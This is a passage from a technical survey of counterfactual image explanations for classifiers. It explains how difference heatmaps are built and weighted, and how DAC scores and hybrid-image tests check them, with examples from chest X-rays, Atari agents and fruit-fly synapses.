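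| Latent shift, Cohen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unlabelled images for the autoencoder | No mask; the bottleneck favours broad, smooth changes |
| Conditional GAN, Singla and colleagues | Yes, while training the generator | Yes, during training | Yes, plus networks that recognise anatomy and devices | No mask; reconstruction losses discourage unrelated changes |
| VA-GAN | No | No | Images sorted by class | No mask; the penalty favours a sparse map |
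| CycleGAN | No | No | Images sorted by class | Whole image |
| GANterfactual | Yes, while training the generator | Yes, during training | Images sorted by class | Whole image |
| DiME | Yes | Yes | Images for the diffusion model | Whole image redrawn |
| DVCE | Yes, usually with a robust helper | Yes | Images for the diffusion model and the helper | Whole image redrawn |
| LDCE | Yes | Yes | A pretrained latent diffusion model | Whole image, in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels |
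| Infilling, Chang and colleagues | Yes, to choose the region | Yes | Images for the infilling model | Only the replaced region |
| Region-constrained | Yes | Yes | Images for the diffusion-type model | Only a fixed region |
| Score-CAM mask, Luu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | A pretrained latent diffusion model, fine-tuned for faces | A fixed region, with slight changes outside it |
| MaskDiME, Guo and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for both edit and mask | Images for the diffusion model | Only where the gradient is largest, updated at each step |
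| FiRe, Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for both edit and mask | Images for a new clean-image network per dataset | One connected patch |

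## Subtracting the images and drawing the heatmap

Two people can draw quite different heatmaps from the same original and counterfactual. After subtracting one image from the other, they have to choose whether to keep the sign of each change, how to merge the colour channels, whether to blur the result, and how strongly to colour a given difference.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, set out a complete recipe. They study agents that play Atari games. The explained model is the agent's policy network, which takes in the screen and gives each possible action a probability. The counterfactual is a redrawn frame for which the agent would choose a different action. The changes are often small and hard to notice, so Olson and colleagues highlight them in four steps:

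1. Take the absolute difference between the original frame and the counterfactual.
2. Blur the result with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood.
3. Put the blurred result into a single colour channel.
4. Combine this coloured mask with the original frame.

The heatmap uses a colour that stands out against the game, such as blue for Space Invaders and red for Q\*bert. The method is based on the saliency maps that Greydanus and co-workers published in 2018. The choice made at each step affects what a reader sees.

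### Sign and colour channels

A signed difference, $x' - x$, shows whether each pixel became brighter or darker, which an absolute difference does not. Fluid looks paler than air on an X-ray, so a signed map would show a removed effusion as darkening at the base of the lung.

*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) uses signed maps for models that output a number, such as a person's age, instead of a class. Red marks pixels that became brighter and blue marks pixels that became darker. The value at each pixel is the average change across the three colour channels.

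Averaging signed changes can make a visible edit disappear. Suppose the generator raises a pixel's red value by 30, lowers its green value by 30 and leaves blue alone. The pixel is clearly redder, but the average change is zero. If the absolute values are taken first, the average is 20. *SCALE* (2026), which edits microscope images of cancer tissue, takes the absolute values first when it measures how far a counterfactual is from its source:

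$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{3|\Omega|}\sum_{u\in\Omega}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\big|x'_c(u) - x_c(u)\big|.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pixels and $c$ runs over the three channels. Without the sum over pixels, the formula gives a heatmap. Olson and colleagues write their difference as an L1 norm, presumably meaning the sum of the three absolute changes at each pixel. This map is three times as bright as a map of their average but otherwise identical.

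A colour difference can also be missing from the explained model's input. Olson and colleagues' generator draws colour frames, but their agent receives greyscale frames shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. If the generator changed an alien's hue but not its grey level, the highlight would be bright even though the agent's input was unchanged.

### The original or its reconstruction as the reference

Generators rarely copy an image perfectly, so the difference between the original $x$ and the counterfactual $x'$ has two parts. With $\tilde x$ for the reconstruction,

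$$x' - x = (x' - \tilde x) + (\tilde x - x).$$

The first bracket is the edit and the second is the copying error. Subtracting the reconstruction from the counterfactual leaves only the edit, whereas subtracting the original leaves the copying error in as well. The table shows three pixels that have grey level 100 in the original and 92 in the reconstruction.

| What the edit does | Original | Reconstruction | Counterfactual | Change from original | Change from reconstruction |
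|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 92 | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| Darkens the pixel | 100 | 92 | 80 | 20 | 12 |
| Brightens the pixel | 100 | 92 | 100 | 0 | 8 |

Comparing the counterfactual with the original shows a false change of 8 at the background pixel and hides a real change of 8 at the brightened pixel, where the edit happens to cancel the copying error. Comparing it with the reconstruction gives the right answer for all three pixels. Ha and Bender use the reconstruction as their reference, as do Cohen and colleagues. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* prints the reconstruction beside the counterfactual and the difference map, so a reader can see which two images the map compares.

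The drawback is that the heatmap now explains the model's output for the reconstruction, which may differ from its output for the original. Cohen and colleagues measured this gap for each of their chest classifiers on batches of 500 X-rays. On X-rays labelled with an effusion, reconstruction alone lowered one classifier's average score from 0.54 to 0.32. On X-rays labelled with an enlarged heart, another classifier's average fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. On X-rays without an enlarged heart, the first classifier's average rose from 0.29 to 0.36. Because the gap varies so much between classifiers and findings, an investigator has to compare $f(\tilde x)$ with $f(x)$ for each image. If they are far apart, the heatmap doesn't explain the score the model gave the original X-ray.

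Anything the autoencoder cannot reproduce, such as a small text marker, stays dark on a heatmap made this way. Subtracting the original image instead would make the marker bright, but the brightness would reflect a copying error, not an edit. A separate map of $|\tilde x - x|$ would show these errors without mixing them into the edit. They are not always small. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) shows three celebrity photographs in which the GAN's reconstructions altered the profile, the eyes and the hair.

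Cao, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation*, take a middle way. Their network sorts galaxies into ten shapes and can also redraw a galaxy as another shape. They compute the edit from the reconstruction and then add it to the original:

$$x + (x' - \tilde x).$$

In the table's example, the background pixel stays at 100 and the darkened pixel becomes $100 + (80 - 92) = 88$. The result keeps the fine detail that the generator would have lost. But it differs from the image the generator produced, so the investigator has to run the model on it to check whether the output is still the chosen one.

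Cao and colleagues see no change in the background of these images and conclude that their encoder correctly separates information about the class from everything else. The images support this conclusion about the edit, but they are not evidence that the background was copied well, because copying errors cancel in the subtraction.

### Blur and threshold

Blurring makes scattered changes easier to see as a region, but it weakens small ones. If a bullet 3 pixels wide and 3 high disappears and each of its pixels changes by 80 grey levels, a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 3 pixels lowers the peak on the map to about 12. A large patch that changed by 12 would look just as bright. In Atari games, the small object may be the one that matters. Olson and colleagues give an example from the submarine game Seaquest that involves a torpedo, and they note that its red highlight is imperceptible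 at the size of the printed figure.

The order of the blur and the absolute value also matters. Suppose the generator leaves faint noise in which neighbouring pixels alternate between 5 levels too bright and 5 too dark. Blurring the signed difference averages this noise to almost nothing. Taking the absolute value first, as Olson and colleagues do, turns every pixel into a 5, so the blurred heatmap shows a faint, uniform difference across the whole image. However, blurring the signed difference would also erase a real edit made of fine light and dark lines.

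A threshold removes weak changes from the map. The threshold can be a fixed number of grey levels or a fixed share of the pixels. A rule that keeps the top 5% always marks about 2,500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, even if the largest change is too small to see. Cohen and colleagues use a rule of this kind when they compare their maps with outlines drawn by experts, keeping as many of the brightest pixels as each outline contains. The marked area is then always the same size as the expert's, though it can still be in the wrong place, and they describe the resulting overlap score as a best case.

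In ACE, the threshold also decides which parts of the counterfactual are restored to the original. According to *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which introduced the method, ACE first dilates the difference map, which spreads its bright areas outwards, and then thresholds it to get the mask. The paper's example is a generator that changes someone's hairstyle when the goal is to change their smile. ACE restores the original hair on the assumption that hairstyle has nothing to do with smiling. If the classifier had learned a connection between the two, restoring the hair would hide that change.

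### Colour scale and overlay

The simplest way to colour a map is to divide every difference by the largest one in that map:

$$h_i = \frac{d_i}{\max_j d_j}.$$

When each heatmap is scaled to its own maximum, the largest change always gets the strongest colour. If the largest change is 4 grey levels in one counterfactual and 80 in another, both heatmaps have a vivid red peak, although hardly anyone could see the first change in the image itself. A reader who compares the two would think the edits were equally strong.

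A fixed scale avoids this but makes many maps hard to read. If full colour means a change of 255, a change of 80 gets 31% of full colour and a change of 4 gets under 2%. Ha and Bender note that subtle changes appear only in faint colours on their maps. When several heatmaps appear together, a common maximum works better. If that maximum is 80, the change of 4 gets 5% of full colour, which is correctly faint. A single map needs a colour bar marked in grey levels.

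Scaling each heatmap to its own maximum would make the tiny differences in some of Cao and colleagues' galaxy counterfactuals look as striking as the large differences in others. Turning a round galaxy into a cigar-shaped one visibly stretches it, but counterfactuals between types of spiral galaxy look almost the same as the originals because the network's compression discards fine structure such as the spiral arms.

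An average such as the one in *SCALE* measures the size of the edit, but it can't replace the map, because a change of 80 levels in 1% of the pixels and a change of 0.8 levels in all of them both average 0.8.

Laying the heatmap over the original shows which object changed, but it makes the colour harder to judge. Suppose the mask is added to the blue channel. A white pixel already has the maximum blue value of 255, so it stays white however much it changed. A black pixel with a mask value of 60 turns a dark blue that is easy to miss. Olson and colleagues choose a new colour for each game, which helps with the first problem. A separate heatmap avoids both problems, but the reader has to look back and forth between the two images to find the location of a change.

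### One counterfactual or a sequence

Many methods can produce a series of images in which a finding gradually fades or grows. Cohen and colleagues summarise such a series in one heatmap. They subtract the unshifted reconstruction $x'_0 = D(E(x))$ from every shifted image $x'_\lambda$ and keep the largest absolute change at each pixel:

$$A_i = \max_\lambda \big|x'_{\lambda,i} - x'_{0,i}\big|.$$

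The paper calls this rule latentshift-max and reports that it worked best. One alternative subtracts one end of the series from the other. Another averages the differences between consecutive images. A third averages over the whole series.

Cohen and colleagues found it hard to see any difference between the resulting maps, and a small calculation suggests why. Suppose a pixel has the values 70, 90, 100 and 104 as the finding goes from weak to strong, and 100 is the reconstruction. The maximum rule gives 30, and subtracting the ends gives 34. The three steps are 20, 10 and 4, which average 11.3, a third of 34. Whenever pixels change without reversing direction, the average step is the difference between the ends divided by the number of steps, so the average-step and end-difference maps look identical after each is scaled to its own maximum.

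The rules give different results when something, such as the edge of a rib, passes over a pixel. The pixel's values across the series might be 100, 160, 100 and 100. Subtracting the first image from the last gives zero, while the maximum rule gives 60. The maximum rule misses less, but it can take the values of neighbouring pixels from different images in the series. The heatmap may then combine changes that never appeared together, so no single change in the model's output corresponds to it.

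*ACAT* (2023) also uses two counterfactuals, a positive and a negative version of every scan, but does so to keep the procedure the same whatever the classifier predicts. With only one, a stroke lesion could be mapped by editing the brain scan until the classifier scores it as healthy, but a healthy scan would need the opposite edit. *ACAT* takes the absolute difference between each version and the original. Merging the two resulting maps would mix changes that strengthen the finding with changes that weaken it.

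### Changes that subtraction draws badly

Subtraction compares pixels at the same position, so it works best when something appears, disappears or changes shade in one place. An object that moves shows up in two places. If a ship with a grey level of 200 moves across a background of 50, the map shows a change of 150 both where the ship was and where it is now. If it moves by less than its own width, the overlap stays dark and only the two edges light up. Deleting the ship and adding an identical one at the new position would produce the same map. Keeping the sign of the difference distinguishes the old position from the new one but still does not show that it is the same ship.

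Olson and colleagues ran into this with Crazy Climber, a game in which the agent climbs a tower. The climber stays at a fixed height on the screen while the tower scrolls down behind him. In one counterfactual, his legs are positioned to move up instead of sideways, and in another, an enemy above him is gone. Both changes are easy to understand from the redrawn frames, but the tower has moved too, and they call the highlights "difficult to interpret". Cohen and colleagues instead show movement with optical flow, which estimates where each part of one image has gone in the next.

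If the counterfactual shrinks the heart, the heatmap shows only a bright rim, because the tissue in the middle looks the same before and after. The rim's brightness depends on the contrast between heart and lung, so more shrinkage makes it wider but no brighter. One of the radiologists who reviewed Cohen and colleagues' explanations remarked that the model often seemed to look at the boundary of an abnormality rather than the abnormality itself. That may be true, but subtraction would produce bright boundaries even for a model that measured the whole area.

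Some attributes have no location at all. If a classifier responds to the overall brightness of a photograph, the counterfactual is brighter everywhere and the heatmap is one even colour. Some colour scales then hide even that. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest difference in the map before dividing by the range:

$$h_i = \frac{d_i - \min_j d_j}{\max_j d_j - \min_j d_j}.$$

Suppose the generator brightens the whole image by 10 levels and one small patch by 12. Rescaling the differences to run from 0 to 1 gives the background a value of 0 and the patch a value of 1. The heatmap then shows a single bright spot and does not show the overall brightening, which made up most of the edit. The search for a counterfactual can also miss global changes. Goldwasser and Hooker point out that a penalty on the number of changed pixels would make it impossible to find counterfactuals that alter something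 global such as the lighting.

Texture can make a heatmap hard to read because small misalignments produce large differences. If the generator redraws an animal's fur with every hair shifted by one pixel, the coat looks the same to a person but is bright all over on the heatmap. A meaningful change of texture can be just as hard to read. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* turns a sorrel horse into a zebra with several kinds of search. Stripes appear in nearly all the results, but searches that edit pixels directly also change many pixels in the background, even when a mask is supposed to confine the edit. These background changes also appear on the heatmap and distract from the stripes.

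### Showing the counterfactual or naming the change

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* that the difference between two images is "not intuitive" and has a weaker connection to the model's decision than a difference in tabular data. In a table, the difference between the original and the counterfactual is already an explanation, such as an income that is $5,000 too low.

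They compare the two images inside the network instead. For each image, they weight the activation maps of one layer by their average gradients, as Grad-CAM does, but keep the negative values. This gives a coarse map $R(x)$ of the evidence for a class. They then split the difference into features that became weaker in the counterfactual and features that became stronger:

$$M_{\text{weaker}} = \max\big(0,\, R(x) - R(x')\big), \qquad M_{\text{stronger}} = \max\big(0,\, R(x') - R(x)\big).$$

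The method reduces noise by averaging $R(x)$ over slightly noisy copies of the original and averaging the two maps over several counterfactuals. In an explanation of why the model classified an image as a hummingbird rather than a nightingale, the first map marks features that favour the hummingbird and the second marks those that favour the nightingale.

These maps are closer to the model's computation than a pixel difference, but their resolution is no higher than that of the layer they come from. Wang and colleagues also scale each map separately to the range 0 to 1, so a negligible gain for the nightingale can look as strong as a large loss for the hummingbird. Their objection may partly come from how they make counterfactuals. They find a small perturbation with an algorithm normally used for adversarial attacks and add it to the pixels, so a plain difference map of their images would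 probably be faint speckle. The objection is weaker when a generator has made a visible change, such as shrinking a heart.

The simplest way to show what changed is to print the counterfactual beside the heatmap. Olson and colleagues recommend this after their Crazy Climber example, and their display shows the original frame, the altered frame and the highlights together. Clicking on the original plays the preceding frames, which helps a viewer tell what was already moving. The highlights show the viewer where to look in the altered frame to see what changed. Olson and colleagues tested this display on people without machine learning expertise, and most of them used both the highlights and the altered frame.

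The viewer still has to describe the change, and an edited face may differ in several ways at once. *Explaining in Style* makes this easier by changing one attribute at a time. Its method, StylEx, trains a GAN using the classifier's output, so that some of the numbers controlling the GAN's images correspond to properties the classifier uses. A search then moves each number up and down on many images and records the average effect on the classifier's score. It selects the number with the largest effect, sets aside the images for which that change was enough, and repeats the search on the rest. The viewer sees a row of images, each with one property altered and the classifier's new probability printed in the corner. For cats and dogs, the properties included an open mouth and pointed or dropped ears. Changes in size and colour are no harder to show than other changes because the method doesn't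 need to mark a location.

Goldwasser and Hooker replace the visual comparison with a list of named changes. They train a separate predictor $g_a$ for each labelled attribute $a$, such as lipstick or glasses, and apply it to both images:

$$\phi_a = \frac{g_a(x') - g_a(x)}{\text{range of } a}.$$

For a yes-or-no attribute the range is 1, so if the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the score is −0.7. The formula works with counterfactuals from any method. The scores can also be averaged over many images, after reversing the sign for images the search pushed in the opposite direction. In an average over 100 counterfactuals for an age classifier, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the attributes most associated with youth.

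A list of attributes can miss a change that would be obvious on a heatmap. In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's examples, the counterfactual for a gender classifier cut a person's hair off below the ears. None of the attribute scores recorded this, because the dataset had no label for hair length, and the nearest label was wavy hair.

Goldwasser and Hooker call these values importance scores, but the formula does not contain the explained model $f$. A large score for lipstick means that the generator removed the lipstick, but the classifier may have responded only to the hair. Like a plain difference heatmap, the named list does not show which changes affected the classifier. Olson and colleagues' recipe has the same limitation, since none of its four steps weights a pixel's change by the model's sensitivity to it. StylEx, by contrast, measures each attribute's effect on the classifier directly.

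## Checking which changed pixels moved the model's output

A difference heatmap can be brightest at a change that had no effect on the model's output. An investigator can find the changes that did have an effect by multiplying each pixel's change by the model's sensitivity to that pixel, or by undoing part of the edit and running the model again. Both methods are easiest to follow on a model small enough to calculate by hand.

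### A model with three regions

Suppose an image has only three regions, with brightness $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the model gives it the score

$$s = 4a + 0b + 1c - 2.5.$$

The logistic function turns the score into a probability, $P = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The original image, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), scores −1.2, which gives a probability of about 0.23. A generator produces the counterfactual (0.7, 0.9, 0.5). It scores 0.8, which gives a probability of about 0.69, so the model's answer changes from no to yes.

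| Region | Original | Counterfactual | Change | Weight | Change × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| $b$ | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The plain heatmap shows the "Change" column. It is brightest at $b$, which the model ignores, and blank at $c$, which the model uses. The entries in the last column, the *weighted difference*, add up to 2, which is the rise in the score from −1.2 to 0.8. All of that rise comes from $a$.

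Swapping regions between the two images gives the same answer and doesn't require knowing the weights. Restoring the original $b$ in the counterfactual leaves the score at 0.8, while restoring the original $a$ returns it to −1.2. An image that combines parts of the original and the counterfactual is called a *hybrid image*.

A threshold on the plain difference, like the one in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, can undo the part of the edit that changed the model's score. A threshold of 0.55 would keep the change at $b$ but undo the one at $a$, and the score would fall back to −1.2.

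Weighting removes the false bright spot at $b$ but leaves $c$ blank, because the generator did not change $c$ and any weight times zero is zero. Ordinary integrated gradients, with a black image as the baseline, would assign 0.8 to $a$, 0 to $b$ and 0.5 to $c$ in the original image, showing that the model uses $c$. The weighted difference shows only which of the generator's changes produced this change in output.

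### Replacing the weights with gradients

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, use gradients instead. They take existing saliency methods that compare an image with a blank baseline and put the counterfactual in place of the blank. The simplest of these methods, input-times-gradient, normally multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. In their version, the change replaces the value:

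$$\left|\frac{\partial f_{y'}(x')}{\partial x'_i}\,(x'_i - x_i)\right|.$$

Here $f_{y'}$ is the probability of the counterfactual's class, and the gradient is the one at the counterfactual image. Their version of integrated gradients averages the slopes along the straight path between the two images:

$$(x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{y'}\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

As with any other baseline, these values add up to the whole change in output, here $f_{y'}(x') - f_{y'}(x)$.

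In the three-region model, the gradient at the counterfactual assigns 0.43 to $a$, although the probability rose by 0.46. Integrated gradients assign it exactly 0.46. The gap widens when the counterfactual's probability is close to 1. If the edit had raised the score to 6 instead of 0.8, the probability would have risen by 0.77, but the gradient at the counterfactual would assign only 0.02 because the probability curve is almost flat there. With a single logistic function, this flattening shrinks every region's share by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. In a deep network, different parts flatten at different points, so the ranking can change too.

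Integrated gradients avoid this problem by running the model on cross-fades of the two images, but these blends are unlike anything in its training data. For example, halfway between a game frame with a ship on the left and one with the ship on the right, the model receives an image with two half-transparent ships. The model's gradients on such blends still count towards the heatmap.

Eckstein and colleagues speak of the counterfactual as the baseline, but their printed formula for integrated gradients starts from the original and follows the counterfactual's class. Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?*, a later account by the same research group, starts from the counterfactual and follows the original's class $y$:

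$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{y}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

With two classes the maps are identical. Reversing the path flips the sign of the change, and since $f_y = 1 - f_{y'}$, using the other class's output flips the sign of the slope, so the two flips cancel. With more classes the maps can differ. For example, changing one region might switch the prediction from class A to class B, and then changing another might switch it from B to C. A map based on A's output would mark mostly the first region, and a map based on C's output would mark mostly the second.

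The 2021 paper adapts two more methods in the same way. DeepLIFT passes the differences between the two images' neuron activations back through the network, so it depends less on the gradient at a single point. The Grad-CAM version multiplies the difference between the two images' activation grids by the gradient at the counterfactual.

### Testing a map with hybrid images

A map built from gradients is still an estimate. To test it, Eckstein and colleagues copy the pixels it ranks highest from the original into the counterfactual:

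$$x_H = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot x'.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the hybrid takes the original's pixels and 0 elsewhere. If the map has found the right pixels, the classifier should move back towards the original class. The mask's score is the size of this movement,

$$\Delta(m) = f_y(x_H) - f_y(x').$$

Older tests of saliency maps deleted the highlighted pixels. When the output fell, it was unclear whether the classifier had lost evidence it relied on or was reacting to the holes in the image. Swapping in pixels from the other image at least fills those holes with something plausible for that position.

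Lowering the threshold on the map gives a series of growing masks. The search then picks the one that minimises

$$|m| - \Delta(m),$$

where $|m|$ is presumably the masked share of the image. This treats one percentage point of area as worth one percentage point of probability. A mask that covers 5% of the image and restores 0.70 of the probability scores −0.65, so it beats a mask that covers 20% and restores 0.80. The formula does not require the hybrid to return to the original class. A 1% mask that restores only 0.45 would beat a 60% mask that restores everything, even though the classifier might still prefer the counterfactual's class.

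Eckstein and colleagues close small gaps in the mask and blur it to avoid hard seams. The blur has a standard deviation of 11 pixels, which is large for an image 128 pixels wide. Blurring a solid disc 22 pixels across this way lowers the mask value at its centre from 1 to about 0.39, so unless another threshold follows, the hybrid there is still mostly counterfactual. Small features may therefore need a mask larger than the features themselves.

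The *DAC score* summarises the results across all the masks as the area under the curve of $\Delta(m)$ against mask size, with both axes running from 0 to 1. With a good map, a small mask produces a large change, so the curve rises early and the score is higher.

Suppose the three regions of the small model are equal in size. The probability of the original answer, "no", fell from 0.77 to 0.31. The weighted map restores $a$ first, so the curve reaches 0.46 after a third of the image. The plain map restores $b$ first, and the curve stays at zero until $a$ is restored too. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 0.38 for the weighted map and 0.23 for the plain map.

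No map of this pair could score above 0.46, because swapping the entire image changes the output by only that much, so the score depends partly on how confident the classifier is about the two images. Random masks don't score zero. If the output recovered in proportion to the area copied, the curve for a confident pair would be close to a diagonal, which has an area of 0.5 under it.

### How the maps compared

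Eckstein and colleagues ran the test on four sets of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits. Synapses contains electron-microscope images of connections between neurons in the fruit-fly brain, and the task is to identify which of six neurotransmitters each connection releases. A network can do this with high accuracy, but human experts cannot. They designed the other two sets, which are synthetic, to expose weaknesses in ordinary saliency maps. In Disc-A, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even. In Disc-B, each image shows two of three possible shapes, and the class is the missing shape.

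A CycleGAN generated the counterfactuals. The table gives DAC scores for VGG-type classifiers, which use an older convolutional design. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the ordinary saliency method and the second is for the version that uses the counterfactual. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens Grad-CAM's coarse map by multiplying it by a filtered gradient map.

| Map | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
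|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Plain difference | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.95 |
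| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.88 |

Every method did better with the counterfactual than without it. Ordinary Grad-CAM scored below random masks on the synapses and on Disc-A. But the test favours maps made from both images. Swapping a pixel that is the same in both cannot affect the output, and an ordinary saliency map can't exclude those pixels because it is made without the counterfactual. If region $c$ of the small model had a brightness of 0.9 in both images, ordinary integrated gradients would correctly rank it first, and this would lower the map's DAC score.

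Comparing the weighted maps with the plain difference is more informative, and the scores are much closer. On MNIST, plain subtraction scores 0.84, the same as the best weighted map. On the two Disc sets, it matches weighted integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and only weighted Grad-CAM scores higher. Eckstein and colleagues explain that the generator often changes very little in these simple, sparse images, so almost every changed pixel is relevant.

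On the synapses, subtraction falls to 0.63 and weighted DeepLIFT reaches 0.79. These are grey, textured images in which a large change in brightness may not affect the classifier's output, while a faint change in the gap between two cells may determine it. Weighting doesn't always help, since weighted Grad-CAM scores 0.62 and weighted input-times-gradient 0.65. The classifier was confident about the counterfactuals in this experiment, and gradients tend to be flat in such cases, which may be why input-times-gradient, which uses a single gradient, gained so little from weighting.

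Eckstein and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with ResNet classifiers, which have a different design. Plain subtraction had the highest score on MNIST, 0.83, and tied for the highest on Disc-B, 0.98. They left out Disc-A because their ResNets did no better than chance on it, and they did not train a ResNet on the synapses. The large advantage of weighting over plain subtraction has therefore been shown only on the synapse dataset, with one classifier. That dataset is the most like the images people want explained, but it would be good to see the result on a second one.

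### From masks to measured differences in synapses

The same group later used the method to find out what the synapse classifier had learned. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly identified the transmitter at 87% of individual synapses. Ordinary saliency maps highlighted areas too large and variable for the researchers to interpret. They translated each image into another transmitter's class, ranked the changes with a modified DeepLIFT, and looked for the smallest mask that changed the classifier's answer back.

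They compared the paired images inside these masks and found at least one distinguishing feature for every pair of transmitters. They counted a feature only if it appeared in both directions of translation. For example, translating a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine synapse brightened the cleft, the gap between the cells, and the reverse translation darkened it.

They then checked the features on real images. Annotators who did not know the predicted transmitter outlined structures in 222 original synapse images from three transmitter classes. Acetylcholine synapses did have brighter clefts than glutamate or GABA synapses. Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles (the sacs that hold the transmitter) than GABA synapses, and darker T-bars (structures at the release site) than acetylcholine synapses.

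The measurements on real images show that the transmitter classes differ, but they would have come out the same even if the classifier had relied on something else. The hybrid test shows that the classifier responded to what changed inside the mask, but not which changed property mattered. If the mask covers the cleft, the cleft's brightness, width or texture may have moved the output, and a person has to interpret what changed. An edit that altered only the brightness would show whether brightness alone moves the output.

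### Keeping only the changes that matter

Funke Lab's *QuAC* (Quantitative Attribution with Counterfactuals), a follow-up method released in December 2024, copies parts of the generated image into the original, the reverse of the 2021 version. If the resulting hybrid changes the classifier's answer, it becomes the counterfactual shown to the reader, without the generator's other changes.

In one of Funke Lab's examples, the generator had needlessly redrawn a cell membrane while changing the transmitter. The search tries 100 thresholds for each saliency method and chooses the mask with the greatest effect for its size. The membrane is unchanged in the final image. Subtracting the original from this image gives a difference heatmap that is dark wherever the mask excluded a change.

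Funke Lab's software guide, *Discriminative attribution from Counterfactuals*, describes this as keeping "only the necessary regions of change", but "sufficient" would be more accurate. When pasting a region into the original changes the model's answer, that region was enough by itself. To show that it was necessary to the generated image's effect, the investigator would have to restore the region's original pixels in the generated image and see the answer change back, as in the 2021 test. The two tests can disagree when several regions carry the same evidence.

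QuAC also replaces the CycleGANs with a StarGAN, a generator that takes the desired class as an input, which avoids training a separate network for every pair of classes. The 2021 experiments needed 45 CycleGANs for the ten digits and 15 for the six transmitters, and each took about five days to train on one graphics card. A thousand classes would need 499,500 CycleGANs.

Funke Lab used QuAC to investigate the classifier's persistent mislabeling of synapses from Kenyon cells, neurons involved in the fly's sense of smell. The classifier labels them as releasing dopamine, but they release acetylcholine. The lab converted these images back towards acetylcholine and examined 100 of the highest-scoring explanations. Three of the common changes also distinguish the two transmitters in images the classifier labels correctly. This suggests that Kenyon-cell synapses look like dopamine synapses. Funke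 Lab proposes testing this by counting the cells on the receiving side, since a longer cleft is associated with more of them.

Ranking explanations by score makes reading them feasible, but it favors small masks with large effects. If the classifier often relies on something diffuse, such as overall contrast, the images where it does so rank near the bottom, and someone who reads only the top hundred may never see one.

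### Which image pairs reach the test

Eckstein and colleagues computed all the DAC scores from image pairs in which the classifier gave the generated image a probability of at least 0.8 for its intended class. The three-region example, at 0.69, would have been excluded. This filter is reasonable, since there is no flip to explain when the classifier's answer stays the same, but it limits the scores to cases in which the generator happened to change what the classifier uses.

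If a classifier relies on a small text marker that the generator cannot draw, most translations would fail and be filtered out, leaving the unusual pairs in which anatomy alone was enough to change the classifier's output. The maps might look excellent but miss the classifier's reliance on the marker. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that translation can fail for a large share of images and that the filter may bias the results. They add that GANs sometimes learn only a few of the ways a class can look, so features of the others never appear. An auditor should therefore report how many pairs the filter removed and look at some of them.

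### The explained model as its own judge

The method ranks the pixels using the explained model's gradients, then uses the same model to score the hybrids made from that ranking. No other model could replace it, because the goal is to find what moves this model's output. But the output can change for an uninteresting reason, such as a seam at the edge of the mask or a pattern like those in adversarial examples. Trying 100 masks and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen mask scored well for such a reason.

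Some hybrids are odd pictures. If the counterfactual moves a ship from left to right, copying back only the left side of the original produces a frame with two ships, and copying back only the right side produces one with none. The game-playing agent may never have encountered either, and its response is little evidence of why it preferred one position to the other. A useful control is to swap another region of the same size and shape, with an equally large plain difference but a low weight. If that also changes the output, the swap itself is probably responsible.

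Running the counterfactuals through other classifiers can provide an independent check. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* does this for images of bowel-cancer tissue, where the classifier predicts microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. The predictions of three independent classifiers, each built on a different pretrained pathology model, shifted in the intended direction as the edit grew stronger.

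Such agreement is good evidence against adversarial noise, which would be unlikely to move all four classifiers' outputs the same way. It is weaker evidence about the model under audit. If that model relied on a shortcut the other classifiers don't use, an accurate counterfactual would change the shortcut without moving their outputs, so disagreement might be the more interesting result. Classifiers trained on the same images can also share a shortcut, and would then agree because they all rely on it.

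### Regions that act together

The three-region model is additive, so undoing one change has the same effect whether or not the others are undone, but deep networks are not additive. Suppose two regions, $a$ and $b$, both change from 0 to 1. One model outputs 1 only if both regions change, and another outputs 1 if either does. Written as smooth functions, these models are $ab$ and $a + b - ab$.

| Test | Both changes needed | Either change enough |
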